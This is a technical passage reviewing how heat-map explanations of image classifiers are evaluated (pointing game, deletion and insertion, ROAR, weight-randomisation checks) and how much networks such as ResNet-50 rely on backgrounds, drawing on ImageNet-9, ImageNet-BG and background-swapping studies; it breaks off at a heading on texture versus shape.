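A heat map can come out the same on every run and still be wrong. It may miss the object in the photo, or it may miss what the network used to reach its answer, and these two errors are easy to confuse. Anyone can see whether the map covers the object, but checking whether it shows what the network used is much harder, because nobody knows that in advance.

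Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photo of a car on a road. If the network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct map has to mark the road, but a test that compares the map with the car's outline will count this as an error. Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) found a real case with VGG-16 in *What You See is What You Classify*. They trained a second network to mark the regions that a classifier uses, and compared its maps with those of five other methods, including RISE and Grad-CAM. For one photo of a train, all six methods also marked the tracks. Stalder and colleagues think the classifier had learned to treat tracks as a sign of a train, because most training photos of trains show them. If they are right, all six maps were correct to mark the tracks, even though the tracks are not part of the train.

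### Does the map mark the object?

The pointing game counts a hit when the highest point of a heat map falls inside the box that a person drew around the object. Accuracy is the percentage of hits, averaged over the classes. For a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, RISE scored 88.94%, below the 90.6% of class activation mapping, a white-box method. On VGG-16, RISE scored 87.33%, against 80% for the best white-box method in the comparison. On COCO, a dataset of more cluttered scenes, the ResNet-50 scores dropped to 55.58% for RISE and 58.4% for class activation mapping.

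A map that always peaked at the centre of the picture would also score many hits in the pointing game, because people tend to put their subject there. The game is evidence about the model only if the model relies on objects, and someone searching for shortcuts doesn't yet know whether it does. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that good pointing accuracy may not reflect what causes the network's output.

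Other tests use the whole map rather than its peak. Murphy and Shrestha measure the share of a map's positive scores that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. They report this separately from their tests of faithfulness, and the two kinds of test can rank methods differently. Among the white-box methods they ran on ResNet-50, Integrated Decision Gradients placed 61% of its positive scores on the object and Blur-IG placed 57%, but Blur-IG's maps better predicted the network's output when pixels were removed and restored.

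### Deletion and insertion

To test whether a map marks what the network used, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in the order that the map ranks them and watch the class score. Their deletion test works as follows:

1. Run the network on the full image and record the class score.
2. Set the next $N$ pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, to zero, run the network again and record the new score.
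3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the score collapsed as soon as the top-ranked pixels disappeared. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. It computes the area in the same way, but here a large area is good.

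In the four-cell image from the previous section, the class score was 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6C, where A and B lie on the object and C and D on the background. One map ranks the cells C, A, B, D, which is consistent with the formula. Another ranks them A, B, C, D, which puts the object first but contradicts the formula.

| Order of deletion | Full image | One cell hidden | Two | Three | All four | Area |
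|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B, D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |

The map that highlights the background does better on the deletion test, where its area under the curve is half the other map's. It also does better on the insertion test, scoring 0.75 against 0.50. But because its highest point lies on the background, it does worse in the pointing game than the other map, which is wrong about the model.

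Deletion and insertion can also disagree. The either-or classifier gives 0.9 if A or C is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. Suppose a map ranks the cells A, B, D, C, putting the background cue last. Its insertion area is 0.80, the best possible, because restoring A alone brings back the full score. Its deletion area is also 0.80, the worst possible, because the score stays at 0.9 until C is removed. Like a search for sufficient regions, insertion can miss a shortcut entirely, but deletion exposes the omission. A paper that reports only insertion scores therefore gives weak evidence that a network has no second cue.

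Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion and a constant fill value for deletion. Inserting pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges around the visible region, and if that region is oval, the network may classify it as a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids these edges. Blur doesn't suit deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail.

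Their results on the ImageNet validation images were:

| Network and test | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window (occlusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| VGG-16, deletion | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| ResNet-50, insertion (higher is better) | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| VGG-16, insertion | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

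RISE came first in every row of the table, ahead even of the white-box Grad-CAM. Its lead was clearer for insertion than for deletion. On VGG-16, RISE beat LIME at deletion by only 0.0034, and its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 between runs. RISE also used 4,000 or 8,000 masked images per photo, while LIME used 1,000. The table therefore shows that RISE beat LIME as the two were configured in 2018, but not that RISE is better in general.

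### Why the scores cannot be compared between papers

ResNet-50 has better insertion scores than VGG-16 but worse deletion scores with every method in the table, although Petsiuk and colleagues write that its values are better and that this makes sense for a better classifier. A likely reason for the mixed result is that both areas grow with the network's confidence. If the four-cell classifier returned exactly half of each score, the same map would be just as right about the model, but its deletion area would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, which looks twice as good, and its insertion area would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, which looks half as good.

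Newer papers have changed the test itself. Murphy and Shrestha report a single number, insertion minus deletion, and the best method on ResNet-50 scored 0.1987 when they ranked pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign. The same subtraction for RISE in 2018 gives 0.62. It would be a mistake to conclude that the field has gone backwards, because hardly anything about the two measurements matches:

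| | Network | Class score | Deletion fill | Insertion fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | ResNet-50, weights available in 2018 | probability | constant | blur |
| Murphy and Shrestha | ResNet-50, V2 weights | logit | blur | blur |
| *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* | ResNet-50 | probability | average colour | average colour |

The last row comes from *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark of nine measures. Both 2026 papers cite the RISE protocol as their template, but neither uses its combination of fills.

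The choice of images matters as much. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, tested a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on images cut into about 64 regions. One of their methods, a greedy search, adds the region that raises the class score most at each step. On images the network classified correctly, it had an insertion score of 0.8407 and a deletion score of 0.1301. On a set made for studying how to repair wrong answers, the same search on the same network had an insertion score of only 0.5482.

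The greedy search's insertion score of 0.8407 is well above the 0.7267 that RISE achieved on ResNet-50, and some of that gap would probably remain in a fair comparison. But the search picks regions by the same quantity that insertion measures, so it is almost certain to score well. Deletion is a more independent check, and it worsened from 0.1301 to 0.1420 when Gu and colleagues raised insertion to 0.8478 by giving the search a better starting set.

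### Did the score fall because of the evidence or because of the mask?

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) raises the most serious objection to deletion and insertion, an objection that applies to every paper in the table. A photo with a third of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the class score may drop because of the mask rather than the loss of evidence. The objection also applies to the black-box methods themselves.

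Stalder and colleagues kept only the regions that their method had selected and turned the rest of each image black. On PASCAL VOC, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 78.2 to 73.2 for ResNet-50 and from 74.2 to 72.8 for VGG-16. They suggest that the black area may have misled the networks, which had not learned to recognise objects on black, or that the networks had lost useful background cues, such as the blue and green around cows. The experiment can't show whether the mask distorted the result or the networks rely on a shortcut. Stalder and colleagues also report that an entirely black image gets relatively high scores for all classes, so black is not neutral for these networks.

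In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They divided each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, blacked the patches out a few at a time, and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. The predictions shifted towards a handful of unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Depending on which patches were missing, the network classified a photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Such labels are reasonable for a picture full of black squares but have little to do with flatworms. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to its original one. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least important patches first.

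If the four-cell network predicted "maze" as soon as any one cell went black, and the original class score dropped to zero, every order of deletion would get an area of 0.11. The test could no longer distinguish faithful maps from unfaithful ones, and every map would seem better than the best map did before. A very low deletion score can therefore occur because masking even a small part of the image disrupts the network's prediction.

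Other fills helped only a little. The average colour of the dataset, a random colour per image and random colours per pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias without removing it, and a person can still roughly make out the object in a fully blurred image. The same pattern appeared with a VGG-16 and with images masked by superpixels. Very large patches reduced the effect, so RISE, whose masks have large cells and soft edges, may be somewhat less affected, but Jain and colleagues did not test it.

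They did test LIME, with discouraging results. They made LIME maps for the same ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The maps agreed barely more than random maps would. They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: LIME for this network, LIME for the same architecture trained from another random start, LIME for a different architecture, and a random ranking. Removing the patches changed the network's answers at about the same rate in all four cases, so by this test a LIME map of the ResNet-50 was no better than a random one.

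The bias can also make a network appear to use a shortcut. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to list the objects in COCO photos, then blacked out the people. Its predictions for the other objects often changed too, which could suggest that it uses people to recognise, say, skateboards. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out, kept its other predictions much more consistent. This suggests that the ResNet-50 was reacting partly to the black shapes, though the two networks might also differ in how much they rely on people.

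Training on masked images largely fixed the problem. When Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, its answers were far more stable, and its LIME map clearly beat the other three. They used the same LIME settings as before, so the earlier failure can't be due only to too few samples. PyTorch's V2 weights also come from training with blanked-out rectangles and may suffer less from this bias than the V1 weights. This is a guess, since the original ResNet-50 in these experiments was trained with only a simple recipe of crops and flips.

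### Retraining the network on masked images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had already built a retraining test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels that a heat map ranks highest in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, low accuracy suggests that the removed pixels probably held information about the class. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each of 18 kinds of map at each percentage, a total of 450 for ImageNet alone.

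When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, without using a heat map, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information the ordinary network needed was therefore still in the images in some form, but it couldn't use it. Without the retraining, nearly the whole drop would have been attributed to lost information.

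They tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to remove.

On real images, three standard white-box maps did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. They were plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the photo) and Guided Backprop (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network). All three had seemed to work when Hooker and colleagues skipped the retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random.

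Hooker and colleagues tested no black-box methods, which is understandable given the computation required. RISE with 8,000 masks would need more than ten billion runs of the network to produce heat maps for all of ImageNet's training and validation images. At the 8.4 seconds per image that Novello and colleagues measured, this would take one graphics card about 130 days, not counting any retraining.

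ROAR also has a problem of principle, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because it tests a different network from the one the map explains. This matters especially for shortcuts. Suppose a network recognises cows only by grass, and a faithful map highlights the grass. ROAR removes the grass from every image and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the cows themselves. Accuracy barely falls, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing different fractions of the pixels, so that a sudden drop in accuracy reveals when the last redundant cue has gone. This helps to detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which cues the original network used.

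Song, Cha and Seo (2023) make this argument formally in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Their example uses two-pixel images in which the first pixel always equals the label and the second is noise. Some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second, and a faithful map marks whichever one the model uses. A constant map marks the first pixel regardless of the model. The constant map scores higher under ROAR because removing the pixel it marks always removes the label information, whereas removing the faithful map's pixel does so only half the time. ROAR therefore gives higher scores to maps that find information about the label in the data, even if the model does not use that information.

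They also show that people can improve a ROAR score without learning anything new about the model. Let $A$ be a heat map, $\tilde A$ a blurred version of it, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the model together with the explanation method. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model:

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had noticed something similar on a small scale, when smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR result up to the level of Grad-CAM's.

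The inequality alone isn't conclusive, because blurring can also remove noise, and a less noisy map may rank the pixels better even though it contains no new information. A simpler experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing. They removed half of each image in CUB-200, a dataset of bird photos, and retrained a ResNet-50. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about the model, but a ROAR table would rank the rectangle far ahead, because scattered gaps are easier to fill in from neighbouring pixels than a large hole is. This may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these two seemed to remove whole objects.

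### Scrambling the network instead of the image

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new heat map at each stage. Randomising all the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that still looks the same can't have been showing what the network had learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

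Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights became random. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map, hardly changed. Both methods produce crisp, attractive pictures that follow the object's outlines, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without any network.

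Integrated gradients and a related method, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, gave mixed results. On an Inception network, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. A viewer would have noticed little change, even though the map's ranking of evidence for and against the class was no longer related to the original. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) also found that a bird remained visible on VGG-16 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and splits it among each layer's inputs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized.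 This fits the failure of Guided Backprop, which modifies the gradients.

Critics accept that a map should depend on the model but doubt that this test measures that dependence well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed other classification tasks, on which Guided Backprop and plain gradients did equally well, so a failure may depend on the task as well as the method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. Maps score well if they change after randomisation, and two maps of pure noise differ about as much as possible. They prove this for SSIM, a common measure of how similar two images look. The test therefore unfairly favours noisy gradient maps.

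Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network's upper layers disrupts it less than one might expect. In a VGG-16 with its first 12 layers intact, plain surfaces such as a lake or a lawn produced little response in those layers, so they stayed unimportant whatever the random layers did. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated, because the residual connections carry the signal past that layer. If the network has barely changed, a faithful map shouldn't change much either. When Binder and colleagues tested the same methods by blurring parts of the image, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

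This last comparison isn't decisive, since covering parts of the image has the problems described above. The randomisation test still works as a minimum requirement. A map that stays the same when every layer is random can't show what a network has learned, and intact lower layers can't explain the lack of change because there are none. Among maps that do change, the amount of change is a poor way to choose the best.

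Black-box maps have an advantage here because they depend on the network's scores and must change if the scores do. But they can also reflect the structure of the image. LIME's superpixels follow the edges in the photo, so a neat boundary around a bird's head is not evidence that the network recognises heads, since a LIME map of a network with random weights would have one too.

### What a careful experimenter should report

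None of these tests compares a map with what the model actually relies on, because this is unknown for an ordinary ImageNet network. Researchers can get around this by planting a shortcut. A score is informative only alongside the conditions that produced it, so a report should state the weights, the preprocessing, the class, the kind of class score (logit or probability), the fill, the number of pixels removed per step and the number of queries allowed per method. Deletion and insertion should have separate columns, since a map that leaves out a duplicated cue can do well at one and badly at the other. Overlap with the object should have a third column, with a name that doesn't suggest faithfulness.

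Every comparison also needs a random control with the same shape as the maps. For RISE or Grad-CAM, this means random blobs or rectangles, because scattered random pixels are too easy to beat. The experimenter should repeat the test with at least one other fill, particularly if a method made its maps with the fill that the test uses, since this favors that method. If the ranking of methods changes with the fill, the test does not show which is better.

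The easiest precaution is to print a few of the partly deleted images with the network's top answer under each. If the network labels a flatworm image "crossword puzzle" once a third of the patches are missing, readers can see that the deletion curve also measures the network's response to the pattern of missing patches.

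## Do these classifiers rely on the background instead of the object?

Experiments on thousands of images show that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies mostly on the object, but that an unsuitable background lowers its accuracy by several percentage points. These experiments put the same object in front of a different background and check whether the prediction changes. This is a more direct test than a heat map. If a heat map marks the tracks under a train, the network may have used the tracks, but the map can't show whether it would have recognised the train without them.

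### How ImageNet-9 separates objects from backgrounds

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). It groups 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The classes are broad because the method requires photos with a box drawn around the object, and ImageNet has too few of these per original class. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

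To cut out an object, Xiao and colleagues started from its box and used GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, to find the outline. They then went through the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs, such as those that had kept much of the background. From the cut-outs they made seven altered versions of the dataset:

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged |
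| Only-BG-B | black box | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | box covered with copies of a strip of background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a random image of the next class in the list |

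Xiao and colleagues avoided using a neural network to fill the holes left by removed objects, because it might have learned to repair a damaged flower by adding an insect. Even so, the size of the removed box in the background-only images hints at the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on these images, compared with 11% for guessing among nine classes.

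### The background gap

Comparing Original with Mixed-Rand would overstate the effect of the background, because cutting and pasting also leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Mixed-Same images have the same flaws, but their backgrounds suit the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore define the background gap as

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

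They measured it for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and for networks trained only on the nine broad classes, using a larger set of about four times as many images. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only (Only-BG-T) | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
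| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy was 19.9 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on Original, but it was already 13.9 points lower on Mixed-Same, the control for damage from pasting. That leaves 6.0 points for the effect of the background, which would have looked more than three times as large without the control.

The 6.0 points may still understate the problem, because ImageNet-9 counts an answer as correct even if a new background makes the network confuse one breed of dog with another. The figure also comes from one ResNet-50, which scored 77.6% on ImageNet. PyTorch's V1 weights score 76.13%, so that network probably used different weights.

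Across architectures, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested two possible reasons for this difference but left the question open. Training on 144 narrower classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding training images hardly changed it.

Part of the difference on background-only images may come from the scoring. An ImageNet-trained network can also predict one of 630 classes outside the nine groups, such as "lakeside", which is a sensible label for an empty shore. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), which still uses ImageNet-9, scores such networks by adding up the probabilities of the classes within each group.

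### The most striking figures concern nine-class networks

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

This network was trained only on the nine classes, so the 87.5% does not apply to the ResNet-50 that people download. It is also a worst-case figure, since only one of the many backgrounds tried has to fool the network. If each background fooled the network 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 200 backgrounds would fool it for 87% of objects. The figure is relevant if an attacker can choose the background, but it is a poor guide to ordinary photos.

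In the nine-class experiments, about 35% of the test images were also counted as needing their background, because the network classified the original photo correctly but failed once the object was on a random background. This definition doesn't control for the effect of pasting. The network's accuracy was 85.95% on the original photos (Original), 73.80% with the object pasted onto a background of the right class (Mixed-Same) and 53.58% with it pasted onto a random background (Mixed-Rand). More than a third of the loss therefore occurred even with a background of the right class, so some of the 35% probably failed because pasting damaged the picture rather than because they lost their own background.

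Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on Mixed-Rand images, where the background gives no information about the label. All three networks below trained on nine-class datasets of the same size:

| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background only (Only-BG-T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 40.54% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 41.58% |
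| Mixed-Rand | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% | 14.62% |

The background gap disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary photos fell by 12.7 points. Most of this drop seems to come from training on pasted images rather than from ignoring backgrounds. Training on pasted images with suitable backgrounds (the middle row) lowered accuracy by 10.9 points, and making the backgrounds random lowered it by only 1.8 more.

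On two example photos, heat maps for the network trained on random backgrounds highlighted more of the object than those for the ordinary network. Two photos are not much evidence, but the difference is consistent with the accuracy figures, which had already shown that the ordinary network relied more on backgrounds. Heat maps can rarely be compared with a known difference like this.

### Newer tests with ImageNet's own classes

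In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) tested newer networks on ImageNet's original classes instead of nine broad ones. They placed objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with detailed outlines, on real backgrounds (photos of scenes and textures) or abstract ones (white, black or random noise). Annotators gave each class up to four stars for how well its objects survive being cut out.

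The table below includes VGG-19 and ResNet-152, which are deeper versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. ViT-L is a vision transformer, and SwinV2-B and MaxViT-T are later transformer designs. ConvNeXt-L is a modern convolutional network.

| Network | Unaltered | Abstract background | Real background | Drop on real, all classes | Drop on real, four-star classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 65.1% | 60.2% | 16.1 | 11.0 |
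| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L | 81.8% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 18.0 | 12.3 |
| SwinV2-B | 83.6% | 75.1% | 70.8% | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| MaxViT-T | 84.5% | 76.4% | 72.8% | 11.7 | 6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 79.5% | 75.3% | 9.5 | 4.9 |

ConvNeXt-L had the smallest drop. Piekarek and Szyc report it as 6.4 points in their summary, which matches the figure for classes with three or four stars. Transformers did not consistently lose less than convolutional networks, since ViT-L lost more than VGG-19.

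These drops are not comparable with the background gap, because ImageNet-BG has no equivalent of Mixed-Same. The abstract backgrounds help a little to isolate the effect of misleading scenery, since they use the same cut-outs without it. ResNet-152 lost 11.1 points on abstract backgrounds and 14.2 on real ones, so real scenery lowered accuracy by only about 3 points more. The rest of the drop could come from missing context or from poor cut-outs. A maypole, for instance, is not easy to recognise once cut out, and accuracy for that class fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on real backgrounds. Accuracy rose for some classes. On a selection of the networks, accuracy for "typewriter keyboard" went from 54.2% to 74.3%, perhaps because the cut-out removed other objects that have their own labels.

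*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) arranges backgrounds by how closely they relate to the object, rather than choosing them at random. Each background takes the class of the object that was originally in front of it. Two classes count as related if they have similar rows of weights in the last layers of ten trained networks, including ResNet-50.

Across 35 networks tested on about 954,000 images of objects pasted onto backgrounds, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related backgrounds. The average decline was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the objects' size and position and for how hard each cut-out and background was in general. When relatedness was measured by WordNet distance instead, accuracy fell and then rose again. The steady decline therefore depends on defining relatedness by what classifiers treat as similar, which may not match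 what a person would call related.

Six representative networks, including ResNet-50, named the exact class of the missing object from the background alone in 13.3% of cases on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. But a related background didn't always help. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. This happened more often with man-made settings than with nature scenes, and Bersch and colleagues don't know why.

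A few unusual pairs of object and background can account for most of a drop in average accuracy. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, assigned eight kinds of object to eight kinds of background and used half of a pool of 40 classifiers to find the hardest assignment. On new photos, classifiers from the other half were 43.7% accurate with this assignment and 50.3% accurate with random ones. Most of the difference came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the hardest remaining assignment lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

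Li's control for the effect of pasting is stricter than Mixed-Same. Li pasted every object back into its own photo and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. This excluded six of the 20 classifiers, so pasting alone noticeably affects some networks.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that the size and position of the object in the photo can also affect how much a network relies on the background.

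### Better networks use backgrounds more but are harder to mislead

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet-trained networks were also better at classifying images from the background alone. Yet these networks tended to have smaller background gaps.

Both can happen if a network gets better at recognizing both objects and backgrounds. For example, a weak network might add 2 to the logit of the object's class and 1 to the logit of the class that the background suggests, while a stronger network adds 6 and 2. When an image shows only the background, the stronger network adds 2 to the right class instead of 1. When the object and background suggest different classes, the object's class leads by 4 instead of 1, so the background is less likely to change the stronger network's prediction.

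Newer tests mostly show the same pattern. In Li's experiment, the classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most on the hardest assignment, with rank correlations between accuracy and loss of −0.91 on the first set of photos and −0.80 on the second. ConvNeXt shows both trends. Bersch and colleagues found that ConvNeXt networks were among the best at classifying from the background alone, and ConvNeXt-L was the most robust network in ImageNet-BG.

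Accuracy on unaltered photos does not reliably predict how much an individual network will lose on real backgrounds, though. ViT-L was more accurate than ResNet-152 but lost 3.8 points more. MobileNet V3, a small network designed for phones, was almost as accurate as VGG-19 but lost 24.3 points, compared with 16.1 for VGG-19.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) automates training on random backgrounds. A person first marks which patches contain the object in a few hundred training images, and a separate network learns from these to find the object in the rest. A generative model fills the hole left by removing each object. The classifier then trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds, with small changes to the objects' size, position and angle.

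Roder and Schweighofer fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training images, 4,555 birds are on the matching background and 240 are on the opposite one. For a harder version, they removed the 240. They report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

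Ordinary training on the harder version gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the background. Background swapping raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2% (95.1% overall), while the best competing method reached 79.1% and needed exact outlines of every bird. Methods that give more weight to rare combinations of bird and background did no better than ordinary training, because the harder version had none.

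Results varied more on other datasets. For computer-generated pictures of four types of vehicle, swapping raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures, swapping made almost no difference in the easiest setting (88.9%, against 89.1% for ordinary training) and raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest. All of these datasets have a strong background cue built in, so we can't tell from them how much swapping would help on ImageNet, or how much it would reduce accuracy on ordinary photos.

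The quality of the fill mattered little. Replacing the generative model with a plain average colour lowered worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds by only about 2 points. Missing parts of the bird when marking patches was much more harmful, probably because pieces of the bird then remained in the "background".

Some common training tricks made the problem worse. Blending images, pasting pieces of one into another and varying the colours reduced worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds from 33.4% to 15.9%. PyTorch's V2 recipe for ResNet-50 includes the first two, so the V2 network may rely on backgrounds more than V1 does. Running both networks on ImageNet-9 would test this with little compute.

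### Is it a fault to use the background?

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes "object focus" among the qualities of a well-behaved classifier and measures it by how little accuracy drops when the background changes. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, argue against treating every link between an object and its background as spurious. People also use context, especially when the object is blurred or partly hidden, and a classifier that doesn't use it loses information.

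Probability theory makes it clearer what the two sides disagree about. Let $o$ be the appearance of the object and $b$ the background. If the two are independent within each class $c$, then

$$P(c \mid o, b) \propto P(c)\, P(o \mid c)\, P(b \mid c)$$

The last factor is the background's contribution, and including it makes the answer more accurate as long as $P(b \mid c)$ is right. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and an animal's appearance favours "cow" by 4 to 1. If sand was 19 times as common behind camels as behind cows in the training photos, the combined odds favour "camel" by 19 to 4, a probability of 83%. This is correct for photos like those in the training set. On a beach where both animals are equally likely to stand on sand, the background should not affect the answer, and the probability of "cow" should be 80%. The network gets this wrong because it still uses the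 $P(b \mid c)$ from the training photos, as in the well-known example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

On ordinary photos, the background helps classifiers far more often than it hurts them. Xiao and colleagues found that it misled their nine-class network on only about 3% of the original images. They still consider this reliance on backgrounds excessive, because people could recognise the object in most ImageNet photos without its surroundings.

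Janouskova and colleagues measured how cropping out the background affects a classifier's accuracy. They used a detector to find the object, cropped the photo tightly around it, and gave the crop to a small ConvNeXt. Accuracy hardly changed on ImageNet's validation images, from 82.35% to 82.23%, but rose from 71.62% to 77.64% on photos of animals in unusual surroundings. Many fungi grow only in certain places, so their surroundings help identify them. A network fine-tuned on cropped photos of fungi scored 44.96%, against 47.57% for one that used full photos.

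Cropping also enlarges the object, and any gain from this can be mistaken for a benefit of removing the background. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in unusual positions and places, cropping to the detected object raised accuracy from 25.70% to 39.25%. Cropping to the centre of the picture, without detecting the object, raised it to 37.53%.

Janouskova and colleagues run the classifier on both the crop and the full photo and keep the more confident answer, after weighting each by how clearly the detector found an object. This combination scored 83.38% on ImageNet and 77.69% on the animals in unusual surroundings, as good as or better than either input alone. But it doesn't detect when a confident answer rests on a misleading background. With a ResNet-50 on Spawrious, where the backgrounds change between training and testing, the combination scored 91.91%, compared with 96.38%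 for the crop alone and 80.90% for the full photo.

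## Do these classifiers go by texture rather than shape?

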